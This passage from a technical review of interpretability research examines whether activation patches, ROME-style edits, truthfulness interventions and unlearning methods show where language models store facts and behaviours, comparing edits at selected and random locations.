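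All the Qwen cases came from patches at the last token in one layer. In each case, the patch pushed neurons that are active on natural prompts outside their usual range. Patching the whole activation at the same place never produced such cases. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they had no planted pathway to switch off, and so cannot confirm that the answer came from a mechanism the model does not use. Later layers may also respond to the clamping itself, which would distort the measure.

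The low figures for standard methods cover only the routes that HPC can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same cut-off caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, and only in about every second layer of the two largest models. It would miss a route through other token positions or through a change in attention patterns.

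Attention seems to be an important omission. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS directions with patches of the whole activation in six small unmodified models, across 78 tasks. They tested 18,221 places, each a part of the sentence at one layer, and the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of them. Freezing attention at its values from the unpatched run removed 58% of the total excess. In one example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation at a verb in a film review produced 9% of the effect of replacing the entire review, while patching the DAS direction produced 86%. Freezing attention removed nearly all of this difference.

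At 4,300 of those places (about 24%), only the DAS direction had a significant positive effect, as in MLP layer 8. This figure is compatible with the 0.8% because Tanyel and Ayvaz counted places with any significant effect, while Liu and Chen counted successful patches that depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The median effect at the 4,300 places was only 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input, and an effect that small would rarely change an answer. Researchers will seldom pick one of these places if they look for the largest effect on a map of the model, but they will include many of them if they count every significant effect.

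### Wrong routes through natural states

A patch can use the wrong route even without producing an unusual state. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Pythia-1B that would make the subject's gender determine the verb's number, so that "The man next to the counter" leads to "is" and "The woman next to the counter" to "are". English has no such rule, but they found an effective patch by adding a linear map of two coordinates after the DAS rotation. The patch used one direction that separates men from women and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

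Unlike a dormant direction, the second direction is used by the model all the time. The patched activation may therefore resemble those that other sentences normally produce, and a check for unnatural activations could miss the mistake, which is in the connection between the two directions.

The gender rule is implausible, but the same method also produced a plausible result. A benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that Llama-3.1-8B might represent the carried 1 separately when it adds numbers such as 27 and 64. Sutter and colleagues found a patch that removes the carry, changing the answer from 91 to 81. The patch combined a direction that separates sums with a carry from those without and an orthogonal direction that shifts the answer by ten. Removing both directions from the model's activations lowered its accuracy on such sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components might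 have compensated for the loss, so this is not conclusive, but the model evidently does not need the two directions to add.

They think such combinations are probably widespread because the required geometry is common, but their evidence consists of a few tasks chosen to demonstrate the effect. Neither their study nor the others estimate how often published findings depend on a wrong route.

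## Edits that succeed where the behaviour is not stored

A patch that works through a route the model does not normally use is a poor explanation of the model, but it may still be a good edit, since an edit is supposed to change the model. Researchers go wrong when they take an edit's success as evidence that the behaviour was stored in the place they edited. Hase and colleagues showed that ROME could change facts at almost any layer of GPT-J. They did not show how it could work in so many places, or whether the same is true of behaviours other than recalling facts.

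Researchers can make three different claims about an edited place, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| An edit works here | Edit this place and check the output |
| An edit works better here than elsewhere | Make an equally well-fitted edit at other places and compare |
| An edit generalizes better here | Compare places on reworded questions and on attempts to recover the old behaviour |

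### Why ROME works in so many layers

ROME edits an MLP layer by adding a rank-one matrix, grᵀ, to its down-projection W₂. If x is the vector of the layer's neuron activations, the edit adds (r·x)g to the layer's output. The vector r therefore determines how much of the vector g the edit adds for a given x.

Makelov and colleagues compared this with an intervention that leaves the weights alone and changes the activation along one direction v:

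| | Rank-one edit | One-dimensional intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Change | W₂ becomes W₂ + grᵀ | x becomes x − (v·x)v |
| Added to the layer's output | (r·x)g | −(v·x)W₂v |

Both add a multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's output. Any intervention of this form is exactly equivalent to a rank-one edit, the one that changes W₂ to W₂ − (W₂v)vᵀ. Finding an intervention that imitates a given ROME edit is harder. For that, W₂v has to point along g, and −(v·x) has to rise and fall with r·x. The solution has the form

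v = αW₂⁺g + u, where W₂u = 0

Here W₂⁺g is a pattern of neuron activity that W₂ turns into g, α is a positive number, and u lies in the null space of W₂. Since W₂v = αg, the intervention adds −α(v·x)g to the output. u does not affect which vector the intervention writes, so one can choose it freely to bring −α(v·x) as close as possible to r·x. In effect, u makes the edit depend on the subject, while the W₂⁺g term produces the new answer.

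For example, a layer with two neurons might have weights W₂ = (0, 1), so it outputs the second neuron's value and ignores the first. For the subject to be edited, the neurons' values are x = (2, 0), so the output is 0. The desired output is 3.

- The rank-one edit with r = (0.5, 0) and g = 3 changes W₂ to (1.5, 1). The output is 1.5 × 2 = 3.
- The intervention with v = (−1, 1.5) has v·x = −2, so it changes x to (2, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1.5) = (0, 3). The output is again 3.
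- Without its null-space part, v is (0, 1.5). Now v·x = 0, and the output stays at 0.

For the edit to succeed, the layer only needed some neuron activity that distinguished this subject from others, even if W₂ had always ignored that activity. The layer did not have to store anything about the answer.

Makelov and colleagues ran ROME on CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL and calculated a matching intervention for each edit. In layers 20 to 35, the edits and interventions had very similar results on every measure they used, including the rewrite score. When they removed the null-space part of v, all the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. If suitable directions are as common in MLP layers as they argue, ROME should work in many layers that don't help recall the fact.

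The match is only approximate. An ordinary patch, where v has length one, usually cannot change the output enough. In the two-neuron example, removing the projection onto a unit-length v raises the output by at most 1. Makelov and colleagues therefore let v have any length, so their intervention is related to subspace patching but is not an instance of it. The part of v outside the null space is also fixed by g, so the intervention cannot reproduce an edit that depends heavily on activity that already affects W₂'s output. The match is close only from layer 20 onward, after the layers around 15 to 19 where tracing effects peak and edits to this model tend to work best. The account is therefore most convincing for the later layers, where ROME's success was most puzzling.

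The researchers did not lengthen what remained of v after removing the null-space part, so the figure of 0.001 shows that this particular intervention depends on the null space, not that every intervention without it would fail. They compared the edits and interventions only by rewrite score, vector alignment, and how much each changed the layer's output overall. They did not test whether related facts changed in the same way.

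### Turning a patch into an edit

The equivalence also works in the other direction. As described earlier, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find directions in GPT-2 XL that changed one fact's answer to another's, and these patches depended on the null space. For each patch, they proved that there is a rank-one edit with exactly the same effect on the layer's output at the patched token. If x₁ is the activation for the original subject and x₂ the one for the other subject, the edit has

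g = (v·x₂ − v·x₁)W₂v, and any r for which r·x₁ = 1

A patch affects one token in one run, whereas an edit affects every token the model processes afterwards, so an edit could have failed even where a patch succeeded. The edits changed the answers about as often as the patches did. The objection that these directions were trained on single pairs of facts is weaker here, because ROME also fits each edit to a single fact.

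*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) provides separate evidence that such edits leave the original fact in place. A single sparse mask, applied to edited models, reversed more than 70% of edits it had not been fitted to. If each edit had overwritten a different stored fact, one mask should not restore so many of the original answers. The MLP layers still contained the original knowledge, and the edits seemed to work by distorting attention so that the model did not retrieve it. Applying the same mask during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%, so most of the edits depended on this shared mechanism.

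### The best possible edit at a random place

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the inference from editing to location on a different behaviour, truthfulness. They re-examined inference-time intervention (ITI), a method by Li and colleagues that makes a model more truthful in three steps:

1. Train a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones.
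2. Select the heads with the most accurate probes.
3. While the model writes its answer, add to each selected head's output a vector that points from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.

The model was Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Intervening on 16 selected heads made the answers more truthful while keeping them informative, and intervening on all the heads worked no better. Those 16 heads therefore seemed to encode truthfulness.

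Wang and Veitch first strengthened this case. They applied ITI to 16 random sets of 16 heads and scored the answers by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. The selected heads did significantly better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing the random sets often had no noticeable effect. But the comparison was biased against the random heads. ITI calculates its vector from the same activations that the probes use, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor vector. The random heads may have done worse because of their vectors rather than their location.

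A fair test requires the best possible edit at each place. Wang and Veitch found it by adapting a method for aligning language models called IPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Here the preferred answer y⁺ was truthful and the rejected answer y⁻ was false. If p is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer and p₀ is the original model's probability, the loss for each pair is

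[log((p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) / (p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))) − 1/(2τ)]²

With τ = 0.1, the target for the logarithm is 5. The goal of training is then to multiply the odds of the truthful answer over the false one by e⁵, or about 148, but no more.

For comparison, they first trained a rank-one change to the output matrix of every attention layer, which they treat as aligning the full model. This gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ITI. To restrict the change to particular heads, they wrote what it adds to the residual stream as

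(q·o) × Σ W_h θ_h

where o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the residual stream, and q and the vectors θ_h are learned. Setting θ_h to zero for every head outside the chosen set means that the edit writes only through the chosen heads.

With this training, the edit at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as aligning the full model. But so did many of the edits at the same random sets of heads that had looked useless under ITI. The selected heads' advantage had come mostly from how ITI calculates its vectors.

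Editing sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits were as effective as aligning the full model, yet no probe on those five heads was accurate. If the same proportion held throughout the model, editing any one of more than 200 heads would work equally well, so a successful edit at one of them is no reason to conclude that truthfulness is located there.

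The choice of head mattered, since 19 of the 24 heads fell short, but the probes did not show which heads would work. The edits were also less local than they sound, because each wrote through one head but its strength, q·o, depended on all the heads in that layer. A random head may only have output information that its neighbours carried, much as ROME can write an answer in response to activity that the layer normally ignores.

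Wang and Veitch found that editing the selected heads had one small advantage, which was slightly better multiple-choice scores. These scores depend on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than on what it writes. The heads might therefore matter more for what the model "knows" than for what it says, though Wang and Veitch do not consider this rigorous evidence. Their experiment covers one behaviour in one model, so it cannot show that random places usually work as well as selected ones. But one clear case is enough to show that a successful edit does not by itself establish where a behaviour is stored.

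### What the comparison with random places adds

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose an optimised edit succeeds at 99% of the places that store a behaviour and at 96% of those that do not. A success then multiplies the odds that a place stores the behaviour by only 1.03 (0.99/0.96). If edits succeeded at only 10% of the other places, a success would multiply the odds by almost 10. An experimenter who edits only the suspected place cannot tell which of these situations applies.

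The random places should be the same size as the suspected one, and each needs an edit fitted to it. Even if edits then work best at the suspected place, it may just be easy to edit. Datta and colleagues found that most facts share the same best layer, so an advantage at that layer is weak evidence of where any one of them is stored. In Dream, one of the diffusion models that Park and Jo studied, edits kept working well in layers far beyond those that tracing, gradients and ablation all identified. A further comparison with other facts or behaviours would show whether the advantage is specific to the one in question.

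### Choosing the place by mechanism

The best evidence that location can help comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and they argue that this is because methods that measure only the output tend to pick components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. Damaging those components may leave the fact available through another route. They therefore looked for the earlier MLP layers that perform what they call fact lookup, adding the fact to the model's representation of the subject.

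"Mechanistic Unlearning" (Guo et al., 2024) studied Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One of its datasets linked 1,567 athletes to their sports. For these facts, the paper trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. CounterFact, another dataset, has too many possible answers for such probes, so the paper used path patching twice, first to find the components that write the answer directly, and then to find the MLP layers that supply those components.

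They then fine-tuned only the chosen components to give new answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching (a faster approximation of causal tracing), or at random, all with about the same number of parameters. They also tried fine-tuning all the MLP layers and the whole model. On prompts in the training format, the edits worked about equally well in every location, so testing whether the edits worked would not have distinguished the locations.

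The differences appeared when they asked the same questions in multiple-choice form. When they edited the model to give individual athletes a different sport, edits to the fact-lookup layers had an advantage of more than 40% over the others in how often the model chose the new answer. In a related experiment, they tried to make a model forget the sport of every basketball player. The next table gives the share of questions the model still answered correctly.

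| Components trained | Basketball players | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| Random | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% |

Edits located by fact lookup do far better than edits located by causal tracing, which supports the idea that where an edit is made affects how well it generalizes. Their advantage over training the whole model is much smaller. Guessing among four sports would give about 25% accuracy, and training all the MLP layers or the whole model already brought accuracy close to that. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding the places causal tracing selects.

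The random components are also a weaker control than Wang and Veitch's. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, then reused the causal-tracing settings for the random components. The best learning rate depended strongly on where the edit was made, so the random components may have failed partly because the settings did not suit them.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old facts could be recovered by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing them on the other half. The models regained up to 63% of the lost accuracy after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to fact lookup. However, edits to random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers or the whole model again resisted recovery about as well as edits to fact lookup. On CounterFact, no model regained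 more than 7%, so this test could hardly distinguish between the edit locations.

In a final test, probes could still recover the original sport from the early layers after most edits, but much less well after edits to the layers that look up facts. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because an edit to a late layer cannot change the activations that come before it. A comparison with random MLP layers at the same depth would show whether the rest arises because these layers look up facts or only because they are early.

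### Tests with a known location

In all these studies, nobody knew for certain where the model stored the facts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B on 90% of a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They then taught the models the other 10% while allowing changes to only a random tenth of the columns of the MLP down-projection matrices. Finally, they tried to remove those facts by changing either the same columns or an equally large random set of other columns.

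Changing the right columns gave no reliable advantage. Lee and colleagues compared four unlearning methods in two models, using two measures of how well the models forgot the target facts and kept the rest. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant (all p > 0.3). With NPO, one of the four methods, changing the right columns in Llama gave an overall score of 0.619, and changing the others gave 0.625. With five repetitions per condition, the study could have missed a small advantage, but not one large enough to justify most of the effort that goes into localization.

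Lee and colleagues also gave the models a more direct target, the MLP outputs of the model that had never learned the facts. Changing other columns reproduced these outputs about as well as changing the columns that stored the facts. An edit can therefore remove a fact without changing where the model stores it, at least for facts stored in this artificial way. But they did not try to bring the facts back afterwards, so the removal could still last longer when the edit changes the columns that store them.

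*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified parameter vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods hardly change these vectors, but mostly suppress their effect when the model runs. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attempts to extract it.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) combined a known location with attempts at recovery. They taught OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on a group's details could change only the random 5% of eligible weights assigned to that group, while training on ordinary text in the same run could change all the eligible weights. They then tried to remove the details of three groups and keep the rest.

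Precision is how well the size or direction of the changes distinguished the weights holding the unwanted details from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three existing methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52, even when they worked. One of them, SimNPO, reduced the share of an email address that the smaller model reproduced to 18%, but its precision was only 0.515. A method can therefore suppress a memorized detail without singling out the weights that hold it.

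An "oracle" method that could change only the right weights cut the share to 2%. In the larger model, it also did much less damage to general knowledge. Removing email addresses with the oracle lowered the score on a standard test by 1.5 points, compared with 29 points with SimNPO. When Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other people's details, fewer of the removed email addresses came back with the oracle than with any other method, but the oracle and SimNPO resisted recovery equally well for phone and driver's license numbers.

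The oracle's success does not contradict Lee and colleagues' result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues used the same method on the right and the wrong weights. Boglioni and colleagues compared the oracle with methods that differed from it in both training objective and the weights they changed. They did not run the oracle's objective on an equally large random set of weights, which would have shown how much of its advantage came from the location.
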